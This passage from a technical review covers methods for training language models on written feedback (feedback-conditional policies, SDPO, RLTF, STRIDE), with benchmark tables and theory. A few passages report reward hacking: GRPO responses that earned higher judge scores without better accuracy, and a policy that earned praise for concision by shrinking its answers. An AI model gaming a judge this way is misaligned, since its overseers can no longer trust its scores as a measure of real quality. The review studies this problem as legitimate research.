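The online stage starts from the policy trained offline. For each prompt, software adds a positive comment drawn from a pool to the input. The policy writes several responses, and the judge comments on each. The policy then trains on every response paired with the judge's comment, rather than with the positive comment the response was meant to earn.

Suppose the input asks for "Polite and complete", but the policy writes a polite email with no new date. The judge writes "Polite but incomplete", and training makes that email more likely when the input contains "Polite but incomplete". GRPO would have made a below-average email less likely. Here, training makes every response more likely given its own comment, and Luo and colleagues note that the loss amounts to a policy gradient in which every advantage is 1. The email becomes less likely when the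 input contains praise only indirectly, as the policy learns to associate the email with criticism.

Repeating the process strengthens the effect of conditioning. In the idealised case of one fixed comment and a perfect fit, each round multiplies the probability of a response by $p(c^+ \mid x,y)$ again. After one online round, the policy that wrote A 89% of the time would write it 99% of the time. This is also the best policy for the same reward with β at 0.5. After $t$ online rounds, β is effectively $1/(t+1)$, so the pull towards the original model keeps weakening, and nothing in the online objective restores it.

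That may help to explain the method's clearest failure. When the pool contained praise for concise answers, the policy's responses kept getting shorter and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues suspect a feedback loop, in which short answers earn praise for concision and training on them makes the next answers even shorter. If a judge calls a short solution concise 90% of the time and a longer one 60% of the time, for example, each round multiplies the ratio of short to long solutions by 1.5, and ten rounds multiply it by about 58. Removing comments about length from the pool solved the problem, although someone first had to notice that length was the quality being amplified. Responses then grew steadily longer, as they do under GRPO.

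### The experiments

Luo and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and, separately, on general reasoning questions. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, wrote a casual user-style comment, a more careful reviewer-style comment, and a score from 0 to 10 in a single reply. The feedback-conditional policy trained on the reviewer-style comments, and GRPO trained on the same judge's scores. The offline baseline, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, trained only on correct responses.

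| Training | Five mathematics benchmarks | Three general reasoning benchmarks | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% | 36.8% |
| Rejection sampling, offline | 30.4% | 44.6% | 37.5% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline | 28.8% | 43.5% | 38.6% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% | 38.5% |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% | 38.8% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline and online | 38.7% | 47.8% | 39.0% |

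The feedback-conditional policy's lead of 0.3 percentage points over GRPO in mathematics is effectively a tie. It did better on three of the five benchmarks and worse on two. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 25.0% and GRPO scored 20.0%, but on the 2025 problems it scored 7.5% and GRPO scored 13.3%. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer would shift the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points.

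The 38.7% result also depended on the training settings, which included four gradient updates per batch of new responses. With smaller batches and a single update per batch, the policy reached only 35.3%, and other variations gave between 32.8% and 37.7%. The paper's ablations vary these settings only for the feedback-conditional policy, so they don't show how much similar tuning would have helped GRPO.

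Even so, a tie is notable because mathematics suits scalar rewards unusually well. It means a policy can learn about as much from a judge's short comments, using a loss that contains no score, as it can from the same judge's scores.

Scores and answer checks still shaped the data, however. Luo and colleagues describe their method as needing no verifier, scalar conversion or data filtering, which is true of the loss but not of the whole experiment. For the offline stage, they generated eight responses per problem, dropped problems on which all eight were right or all eight were wrong, and kept one correct and one incorrect response from each of the rest. They gave the judge the reference answer for assessing correctness, and used its scalar scores to choose comments for the pool of positive feedback. A developer without scores could presumably choose the positive comments by hand, but the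 researchers did not test this.

Luo and colleagues also argue that their method avoids reward hacking, in which a policy learns to get higher scores from the judge without getting better at the task. Late in training, GPT-5-nano scored GRPO's responses higher than those of the feedback-conditional policy, although the two were about equally accurate. This suggests that some of GRPO's extra score didn't reflect better performance. But when response length collapsed, the policy also earned praise without improving, so training on text doesn't eliminate the risk.

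### Whether the policy follows the feedback

The researchers then changed the comment in the input and measured the effect on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Comment in the input | Accuracy | Responses containing code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely positive | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |
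| Entirely negative | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |

The policy had learned what the comments meant. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned version of the same model, scored between 76.2% and 77.5% whichever comment it was told to expect. Training on bad responses evidently did not stop the policy from giving good ones when told to expect praise, but it left the policy able to answer badly on request.

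The effect was very uneven. The untrained model scored 63.8% on the same problems, so praise added 4.7 percentage points while criticism took away 46.7. In theory, if only correct answers earned praise, conditioning on praise should have removed every wrong answer. The trained policy fell far short of that, probably because it has to start writing before it knows whether its answer will be correct. Producing a wrong answer on request is much easier. (The 68.5% is close to the offline policy's usual score on these problems. After the online stage, the policy scored 76.5%.)

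### The kind of feedback it learned from

The comments in these experiments were much less detailed than a typical critique. The judge had to summarise each response using only adjectives and adverbs, without mentioning where it went wrong or how to improve it. A typical positive comment was "Accurate and clear; concise and coherent reasoning; correct conclusion", which is close to a set of labels for correctness, clarity and length. The experiments therefore show that a policy can learn from several verbal labels at once, but they don't test whether it can use a specific criticism such as "no new date".

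For the same reason, one of the paper's comparisons is hard to interpret. Critique fine-tuning, an earlier method, trains a model to write the critique when given the response, the reverse of what Luo and colleagues do. When they used this method with their comments as training data, the model's average in mathematics fell to 9.1%, from 27.0% before training. They take this as a sign that their own method works better with coarse feedback. That seems right, but critique fine-tuning was designed for detailed critiques. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) got good results by training a model to predict critiques while also training it on an ordinary reward.

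When Luo and colleagues replaced the reviewer's comments with casual, user-style ones, such as "That looks right to me", average accuracy in mathematics fell from 35.3% to 32.8%, which was still 5.8 percentage points above the untrained model. Real users would probably give less helpful feedback, because people who ask a chatbot for help with a hard problem often can't tell whether its answer is correct. GPT-5-nano wrote the casual comments with the reference answer in its prompt, and although its instructions were to react only to the response, its tone may have reflected whether the answer was correct.

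### Criticism from 2026

Hübotter and colleagues object that feedback-conditional policies treat feedback as a goal and don't use it to identify what went wrong in a failed attempt. If a reviewer writes "no new date" about an otherwise good email, the policy learns to associate the whole email with that comment. The training loss doesn't direct the correction to the sentence where the date should have been. Song and colleagues similarly distinguish feedback as a goal chosen in hindsight from feedback as a step in a conversation that leads to a second attempt.

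Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *MulFeRL* that a policy shouldn't be trained directly on feedback, because a comment is not a verified reward. Their method gives the policy feedback only when all its attempts at a problem have failed, and updates the policy only if a program then confirms that new attempts succeed. Starting from the same Qwen2.5-7B base model, their method averaged 46.3% on eight mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. This approach protects the policy from bad advice, but it works only where a program can check the answer, whereas Luo and colleagues' loss can also use comments on emails or stories.

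None of these three papers reran the feedback-conditional policy or used it as a baseline, so the evidence that it ties with GRPO still comes from the original experiments with one 7-billion-parameter model. Much of the later work still uses a score. *More Than a Score* (2026) describes recent studies that combine written critiques with scalar rewards during online training. Luo and colleagues themselves suggested combining their method with verifiable rewards by leaving the feedback slot in the input empty when no comment is available.

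## Teaching a model from its own response to feedback

Unlike feedback-conditional training, two methods from 2026 aim the correction at the faulty part of a response. They get the correction from the policy itself, since a language model can often identify what to change when given a comment on its response. Both methods train the policy to respond as if it had already been given the comment, because users usually want a good answer at the first attempt and won't supply feedback.

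Distillation normally means training one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of a stronger one, the teacher. In self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher, and the teacher differs only in having extra text in its prompt. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, uses the feedback as that extra text and scores the original attempt a second time. Reinforcement Learning from Text Feedback (RLTF), by Song and colleagues, trains the policy either to imitate its own revised answers or to predict the critique.

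### Scoring an attempt a second time

In SDPO, the policy writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and receives feedback $f$, such as an error message. A new prompt combines the original question, the feedback and an instruction to solve the question correctly. The model then computes the probability of each token of its original response given this new prompt. Hübotter and colleagues call the model with the feedback in its prompt the self-teacher. The self-teacher generates no text, so this step is much faster than writing a new response.

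For each position $t$ and each candidate token $v$, the advantage is the logarithm of the self-teacher's probability divided by the policy's:

$$\hat{A}_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

It is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if the feedback makes it less likely.

Suppose the policy writes this email for the student: "I am sorry the assignment is late. I hope you understand." The feedback is "No new date." The table gives invented probabilities for the word after the second "I".

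| Candidate word | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | Advantage | Push on the word's raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hope" (the word in the draft) | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 | −0.47 |
| "will" | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| "am" | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 | −0.01 |

The last column shows how strongly the update raises or lowers the raw score from which the model computes each word's probability. It is the word's advantage minus the policy's average advantage (−0.61 here), multiplied by the word's current probability. Training makes "will" more likely, which makes the model more likely to write "I will submit it on Friday". The feedback barely affects the apology. If the probability of "sorry" goes from 0.90 to 0.91, its advantage is 0.01, whereas GRPO would have given "sorry" and "hope" the same advantage.

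Text2Grad has trouble with omissions because missing text has no span to mark. SDPO can penalise the words that took the missing text's place, if the model connects the comment to the right spot. In one example from the SDPO paper, Qwen3-8B wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The self-teacher's predictions differed from the original code mainly where the code set the end of the range.

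The training loss is the KL divergence from the policy's next-token probabilities to the self-teacher's, summed over the response. Hübotter and colleagues prove that its gradient is an ordinary policy gradient with these log-ratios as the advantages, so a developer can reuse existing GRPO code by swapping the advantages. The gradient doesn't pass through the self-teacher, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore feedback.

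In practice, SDPO computes advantages for the 100 likeliest tokens at each position and one more for all the others combined. A response of 250 tokens therefore gets 25,250 advantages, compared with one under GRPO. The paper also shows that the objective is equivalent to maximising a reward for each token, equal to the log-probability the self-teacher gives it, plus a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. The objective can therefore still be written in terms of a scalar reward, as it could with feedback-conditional policies.

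The self-teacher is the policy, so it changes during training, which can make training unstable. In a coding experiment with no safeguard, the best accuracy was 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Freezing the self-teacher at its starting weights gave 48.8%, and two ways of letting it change slowly gave 49.3% and 50.6%.

### Results on code

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems from early 2025. After a failed attempt, the test environment returned the kind of message a coding website shows, such as "division by zero" with the line number and the input that caused it. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated responses.

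These figures don't measure performance on new problems. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same 131 problems were used for both training and evaluation. Training used only half of the tests for each problem, so a program could not pass the evaluation just by satisfying the tests used in training. But the result is mainly evidence that SDPO learns a fixed set of problems faster and better than GRPO.

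SDPO's lead over GRPO also depended on the model. It was slight with the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with model size. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an older model family, SDPO did worse than GRPO. A plausible reason is that a weak model may not work out from an error message what to change, in which case the log-ratios are mostly noise. Mixing the two kinds of advantage, with a weight of 0.9 on GRPO's, helped the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one. Hübotter and colleagues expect the method to suit stronger models, though they tested nothing larger than 8 billion parameters.

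### How much of the gain comes from the text

The comparison on code changes two things at once, because SDPO uses error messages that GRPO never receives and also gives each token its own advantage.

A separate set of experiments used no textual feedback. The tasks were answering undergraduate science questions and choosing the correct calls to software tools, and the environment reported only whether an answer was right. Instead of a comment, the self-teacher's prompt contained one of the policy's own correct responses to the same question. SDPO still beat GRPO, with an average accuracy of 70.2% against 66.6%. Without textual feedback, that lead must come from the denser credit and from the use of a correct response as an example. The table shows the best accuracy within five hours of training.

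| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Tool use | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

GRPO outperformed SDPO in biology with both models and in tool use with Olmo3. SDPO's biggest lead, in chemistry with Olmo3, was partly due to GRPO's settings, which were the same for every task. When the researchers tuned both methods separately for each task and model, GRPO reached 67.7% in chemistry with Olmo3 and SDPO stayed at 80.0%.

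Two further tests on the coding problems help separate the causes. In one, the researchers averaged all of a response's SDPO advantages into a single number, which removes the denser credit. This version did worse than full SDPO but still clearly beat GRPO, so the extra information in the self-teacher's prompt helps somewhat even without the denser credit.

The other test varied that information. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% when the self-teacher received only error messages, 42.6% when it received only the policy's own correct responses, and 48.3% with both. The error messages were therefore worth 5.7 percentage points on top of the correct responses. In the paper's standard prompt, the error message appears only if no response in the group was correct. The text probably helps most on those problems, where GRPO gets no signal because every reward is the same. (Also showing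 the self-teacher the original attempt lowered accuracy to 44.5%, because it then tended to repeat that attempt.)

Hübotter and colleagues tested this situation on nine problems, each of which the untrained Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. SDPO trained the model on one problem at a time, using the feedback on its failures. Within 2,750 attempts, it found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the untrained model and 35.6% for keeping past feedback in the prompt without training. Training on a pass/fail reward alone could not have started until the model first solved the problem.

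This is the best evidence in the paper that text supplies something a pass/fail reward can't, though nine problems is a small sample, and the researchers kept only problems that at least one of the three methods had solved. A single round of feedback was rarely enough. On 78% of the hard problems in this experiment, the initial self-teacher never produced a correct answer, and the model improved through many partial corrections.

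### Imitating a revised answer

RLTF's first method trains the policy on its own revisions. Suppose the policy writes the curt reply to the professor, and a judge comments, "No apology and no new date." The policy reads the original prompt, its reply and the comment, and writes a revision with an apology and a new date. Training then makes the policy more likely to write that revision when it sees only the original prompt.

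Song and colleagues found that this last step matters. The alternative, running GRPO on the whole two-attempt conversation, teaches the policy to use a critique when it gets one, but its first attempt usually improves no more than it does under ordinary GRPO.

A revision isn't always better, so the method weights it by a reward. The gradient for one revision is

$$A(y_1)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0), \qquad A(y_1) = R(x_0, y_1) - b$$

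Here $x_0$ is the original prompt, $y_1$ the revision, $R$ its reward and $b$ the baseline. GRPO would usually set $b$ to the average reward of the revisions. But good critiques may make all the revisions correct, and then every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the cases where the feedback worked best.

Song and colleagues therefore use the average reward of the first attempts as the baseline $b$. If a quarter of the first attempts at a puzzle were correct, $b$ is 0.25. A correct revision then gets an advantage of 0.75, even if every revision is correct, and a wrong one gets −0.25. The signal fades only when the first attempts are already correct and the policy has nothing left to learn from that puzzle.

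The method omits a correction needed for an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Because the policy wrote the revision with the critique in view, each term would have to be multiplied by the revision's probability without the critique, divided by its probability with it. This ratio is a product of one factor per token, so small differences compound in a long text. If the critique changes each token's probability by only 2%, the ratio for a 200-token revision could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 50, and a few revisions would dominate training. In tests, omitting the correction worked better than either of two ways of capping it, apparently because the gain in stability outweighed the bias.

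### Learning to predict the critique

RLTF's second method trains the policy to write the judge's critique when it is given the prompt and the response. The loss is the negative log-probability of the critique, and the method adds it, with a weight λ, to ordinary reinforcement learning on rewards:

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)\big]$$

$J$ is the expected reward over both attempts and $c$ is the critique. This loss trains the policy to recognise that an email lacks a date, not to write a better email. The hope is that the same internal features will also help when it writes emails. The method also provides a training signal from failures. On one puzzle, the untrained model succeeded only about once in 17 attempts, but every failed attempt came with a critique.

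A policy trained this way can also criticise its own answers after training, when no judge is available. Song and colleagues let it revise its answers using its own critiques for up to five rounds. Its accuracy rose more than that of models trained without critique prediction, but levelled off after a few rounds.

SDPO and RLTF both turn feedback into many numbers instead of one. SDPO computes a set of advantages for every position in the response. When RLTF's policy predicts a critique, each token of the critique adds a term to the loss. Imitating a revision is a mixed case, because the revision has a single advantage, which comes from the reward, but the critique influences the words that this advantage weights.

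### Results on puzzles, mathematics and writing

The learner in these experiments was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques. In Knights and Knaves, one of the three puzzles, the solver must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. All results are for a first attempt with no feedback. For the two writing benchmarks, other language models gave scores from 1 to 10.

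| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | RLTF, imitating revisions | RLTF, predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on the DAPO problem set | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
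| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024, trained on DAPO | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are very large on Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path but much smaller in mathematics, at 2 to 6 percentage points over the better version of GRPO on MATH500 and about one problem out of 30 on AIME. Song and colleagues attribute this difference to the puzzles' training and test questions being more alike. Binary Matrix is an exception to their claim that two-attempt GRPO does little for first attempts. Two-attempt GRPO raised accuracy there from 12.5% to 95.0%, which left little room for RLTF to improve on it.

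GRPO used only rewards, while RLTF used comments on each mistake from a much stronger judge, almost 30 times the size of the learner. Some of RLTF's gain over GRPO may therefore come from knowledge passed from a large model to a small one, and a judge no better than the learner might help far less.

Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with one sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. The training method stayed the same, so this isolates the effect of the text's content better than any comparison with GRPO. On both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, the policy that imitated its revisions did worse with the one-sentence version, so the benefit of the critiques evidently didn't come only from having a second attempt to imitate. But the ablation can't show whether the critiques helped by diagnosing errors or by giving away parts of the solution.

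### When self-distillation makes a model worse

SDPO's responses in the science and tool-use experiments were about a third as long as GRPO's. Hübotter and colleagues took this as a sign of more efficient reasoning, since GRPO's responses contained a lot of "Hmm" and "Wait" and sometimes went in circles.

In mathematics, the same change lowered accuracy. Kim and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on about 14,000 varied problems. Their self-teacher saw a full correct solution. SDPO shortened the responses and cut accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%.

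Their explanation is that a model doesn't need to express uncertainty when it is given the solution. On 100 problems, the model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 183 times per response without the solution, but only 9 times with it. A policy that imitates the responses written with the solution stops questioning wrong steps, which it still needs to do when no solution is available.

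Two experiments support this account. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses that it had written with the solution in view, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they instead fine-tuned it on 800 correct responses written without the solution, it scored 51.0%. They also ran GRPO with a penalty on ten words that express doubt, which made responses shorter and less accurate, though the damage was smaller than with SDPO. The penalty experiment is more direct evidence, because the two sets of 800 responses also differed greatly in length.

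The harm depended on how varied the training problems were. With 128 problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high scores on its training problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, the shortening began to hurt even the training score. The chemistry questions where SDPO did well come in only six main types, and the coding test reused the training problems. RLTF's biggest gains were also on puzzles that resembled its training data, so both methods look strongest when the test is close to the training set.

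Kim and colleagues also found that a slowly changing self-teacher gave worse results than a frozen one, whereas Hübotter and colleagues found it slightly better on code. In mathematics, each update made the self-teacher more confident, and the policy then copied the added confidence.

### Learning from text the policy will never see

In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model that handles images and text, again with a teacher that saw reference solutions. The trained model began to write phrases such as "the reference solution says", although its prompt contained no such solution. Such phrases became steadily more common over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. RLTF could have a milder version of this problem, because a revision that opens with "You're right, I forgot the date" might still earn a good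 reward.

Yang and colleagues prove that training can't remove part of the loss. Suppose a problem has two equally common solutions. A teacher given one of them assigns a 90% chance to starting with "Factor" and 10% to "Expand", and a teacher given the other does the reverse. The policy isn't given any information about which solution the teacher has, so the best it can do is assign 50% to each. Its divergence from either teacher is then 0.37, and further training can't lower the average. In general, the remaining loss equals the mutual information between the next token and the text that only the teacher is given, which is how much that text reveals about the token.

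The leftover loss is harmless on average, because the pulls towards "Factor" and "Expand" cancel out. Yang and colleagues argue that they don't cancel in practice, because each update follows one particular solution. Once the policy is near the 50-50 compromise, these individual pulls are most of what remains, and the model starts to memorise which solution goes with which problem. This explanation fits the rise and fall in accuracy, but it is an interpretation of the training curves, not part of the proof. *DemoPSD* (2026) applies the same argument to SDPO and reports that SDPO's performance also peaks early and then gradually declines.

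As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose using a pass/fail reward to determine whether the tokens of a response become more or less likely, and the ratio of the self-teacher's probability to the policy's to determine only by how much. A misleading critique could then waste effort but couldn't turn a penalty into a reward. The method did better after 200 steps than GRPO did after 400, but like MulFeRL, it works only where a program can check the answer.

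### Critiques compared with solutions

Most of this evidence of harm comes from teachers that saw worked solutions, and critiques may be safer. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) review self-distillation for mathematics and propose that information hidden from the policy but shown to the teacher helps only if the policy could reconstruct it on its own when it answers. A critique of an error in the policy's own attempt comes closer to meeting that condition than a worked solution does.

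They cite an experiment by Kara and Ersoy that compared showing the self-teacher a critique with showing it a reference solution. To write the critique, a critic model copied the correct steps of the policy's attempt word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. The policy trained with critiques scored 5.27 points higher than one trained with the reference solution and 16.11 points higher than one trained with GRPO. The reference solution changed the self-teacher's probabilities throughout the response, including at steps that were already right, whereas the critique changed them mainly at the errors. However, the critique was closer to a corrected draft than to a remark such as "no new date", and it required a separate critic.

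The review also describes a drawback that average accuracy doesn't show. In one study, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's chance of solving a problem on the first attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model had become more reliable at its usual approach but worse at finding others.

Researchers disagree about whether self-distillation also weakens older skills. Hübotter and colleagues found that the average score on four tests unrelated to the training fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. Robert and Qader cite another study, in which a model trained on several tasks in turn lost more of its earlier skills with SDPO than with GRPO. They also warn that even random training signals can raise the mathematics scores of Qwen models. That effect can't explain all of the results here, since SDPO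 also worked with Olmo3 and RLTF trained a Llama model.

### Whether the hidden text is doing the work

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested whether the hidden solution contributes to self-distillation's gains in mathematics. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Seeing the solution helped the teacher answer problems it had failed in all 12 attempts, raising its accuracy on them from under 3% to between 41% and 64%.

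But the teacher was poor at finding mistakes. The researchers showed it partial attempts that contained an error and asked whether the work was correct so far. Even with the solution in its prompt, it flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the errors. Its token probabilities weren't a much better guide, since they usually differed from the policy's about as much on correct attempts as on incorrect ones. A teacher can apparently use a solution to reach the right answer without identifying where the policy went wrong, yet SDPO relies on the self-teacher's probabilities to locate the error.

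The researchers then removed the solution from the teacher's prompt. In the setup with the largest gains, the teacher used Qwen3's "thinking" mode, which produces a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and the policy did not. Most of the benefit had come from the teacher's use of this mode. After 100 training steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored 15.2 points higher when its teacher saw only the problem than when the teacher also saw the solution, and the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 8.6 points higher.

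This can't explain gains when the teacher and the policy run in the same mode with the same weights, because a teacher with no extra text would then be identical to the policy, which would have nothing to learn from it. In that setting, Qiu and Agarwal found no lasting gain from the standard method. A modified version, which filters out the part of the teacher's signal due to the solution alone, gained between 0.7 and 1.9 points, so hidden solutions can be of some use. A comparable check for SDPO would be to show the self-teacher an error message from a different attempt. If accuracy rose just as much, the policy would not be learning from the content of the feedback.

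## The argument that text gives richer guidance

The case for training on written feedback instead of scores has four premises:

- Text carries more information than a score about what the developer wants.
- The learner, meaning the model that receives the feedback, can extract this information.
- The information is true.
- The training method preserves it until it changes how the model behaves.

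All four conditions have to hold. The comment "No new date" doesn't improve the student's email if the model ignores the comment, if the email already proposes a new date, or if software discards the comment and keeps only a score of 0.4.

### Whether text carries more information

The main support for this claim is the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. As *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) explains, processing a signal cannot increase the information it shares with something else. A summary of a witness's statement, for example, can't contain more evidence about a crime than the statement does, unless whoever wrote the summary had another source. If someone computes a score $r$ from a critique $c$ alone, and $w$ is what the developer wants to know, then

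$$I(w; r) \le I(w; c)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. One bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

Suppose the student's email has exactly one of four equally likely faults: no apology, no new date, a rude tone or too many words. A critique that names the fault gives two bits of information. If the judge scores the email 0.4 whichever fault it has, the score gives no information about which one to fix.

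The theorem is not enough to show that text gives richer guidance. It allows the score and the critique to be equally informative, and it doesn't show that any lost information was useful. In the HelpSteer3 measurements, for instance, written reasons added little to a prediction of which response most annotators preferred. The theorem also doesn't apply when the score isn't derived from the critique. A program that tests code can detect a bug that a reviewer would miss, so its score of 1 or 0 may contain information that the reviewer's comments lack.

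Text can also repeat what the learner could have worked out alone. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions that models made with and without a user's feedback. On naturalistic examples, a large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it. For a small model, the figures were 26% and 53%. Most of the comments were evidently unnecessary for the large model, which suggests that text adds less information as models get better at finding their own faults.

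### Whether more numbers would do as well

*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores lose information because they reduce a chain of reasoning, which has many dimensions, to just one, so very different errors can get the same score. This describes real scores fairly well, but they lose information because they are coarse and because training treats their size as a measure of quality, not because they have one dimension. A single number with enough digits could encode any critique, for example by giving the critique's position in a list of all possible texts.

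One remedy is to use more numbers, such as a score for each quality or step. The redundant draft and the misspelled one, which both received 0.8, would then get different scores for concision and spelling.

A theoretical example in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) supports this objection, although the paper uses it to show the value of language. A learner has to find a hidden ten-digit string of zeros and ones. If it learns only whether its whole guess is right, it may need 1,024 attempts. If the feedback marks each digit as right or wrong, one attempt reveals the answer. The paper describes these marks as feedback in words, but a vector of ten numbers would carry the same information.

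Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* replies that a score for every step still doesn't show what went wrong or how to fix it. Wang and colleagues, who developed Text2Grad, make a similar point about reward models that score each step, though their own method ends by giving every token +1, −1 or 0. The reply is somewhat persuasive. Marking a 0 in the hidden string as wrong shows that it should be a 1, but marking a sentence in an email as bad doesn't show which of many possible replacements would be better.

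The STRIDE experiments give a rough idea of how much written feedback adds. STRIDE jointly trains a generator, which solves problems, and a verifier, which comments on each step. When the generator fails, the verifier identifies the first wrong step, and the generator restarts from that step and from every earlier one, with the verifier's comments in its prompt. An earlier method, TANGO, trains a similar pair of models but converts the comments into a score for each step.

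On MATH500, the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.6% after training with GRPO, 81.4% with TANGO and 84.6% with STRIDE. TANGO, which uses step-level scores, therefore achieved about two thirds of STRIDE's gain over GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it achieved only about a third of the gain, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

STRIDE also differs from TANGO in restarting failed attempts, so Zhang and colleagues tested the restarts and the comments separately on MATH500.

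| Where the generator restarts | Without comments | With comments |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the first wrong step | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| At that step and every earlier one | 79.1% | 84.6% |

The comments added 3.7 or 5.5 percentage points. Restarting from several places without comments added 4.3 points, and it requires knowing only which step was wrong.

### A theory of learning from feedback

Xu and colleagues give a framework for determining when a learner can succeed using feedback alone. The learner takes an action, such as writing an email, and receives a comment. The action also has a latent reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never receives. The researchers use this reward only to measure how well the learner does.

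The learner considers a set of hypotheses about its task, such as "the professor wants an apology" or "the professor wants a new date". Each hypothesis determines the reward of every possible action. A hypothesis verifier returns 0 if a hypothesis is consistent with a comment and a penalty of up to 1 if it isn't. Xu and colleagues compare this to a unit test in software. If a hypothesis passes, nothing has contradicted it so far, but it may still be false.

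In one illustration, a learner doesn't know whether a coin's probability of landing heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner guesses heads and receives the reply "match", which rules out 0. A longer reply, that the coin seems to favour tails, would also count against 0.5.

The feedback must also be unbiased, meaning that, on average, the true hypothesis fits the comments at least as well as any other. A judge can make occasional mistakes, as long as those mistakes don't consistently favour a false hypothesis.

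Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a task by its transfer eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest list of attempts that can be built under one rule. Each attempt on the list comes with feedback, and a new attempt can join only if two hypotheses both fit all the feedback so far but predict clearly different rewards for the new attempt. If the dimension is small, comments on a few attempts are enough to determine the rewards of all other attempts. If the comments are random text, the dimension is infinite. The older eluder dimension, from 2013, works the same way but assumes that the learner receives rewards instead of comments.

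Their main example is a solution with $L$ steps and $S$ options for each step, only one of which is correct. The reward is 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. With 5 steps and 10 options per step, there are 100,000 possible solutions. The last column of the table gives the average information, in bits, that feedback on a first random guess would provide about the correct solution.

| Feedback | Bound grows with | 10 options, 5 steps | Bits from the first guess |
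|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | $S^L$ | 100,000 | 0.0002 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | $S \times L$ | 50 | 0.5 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | $L$ | 5 | 3.7 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 | 16.6 |

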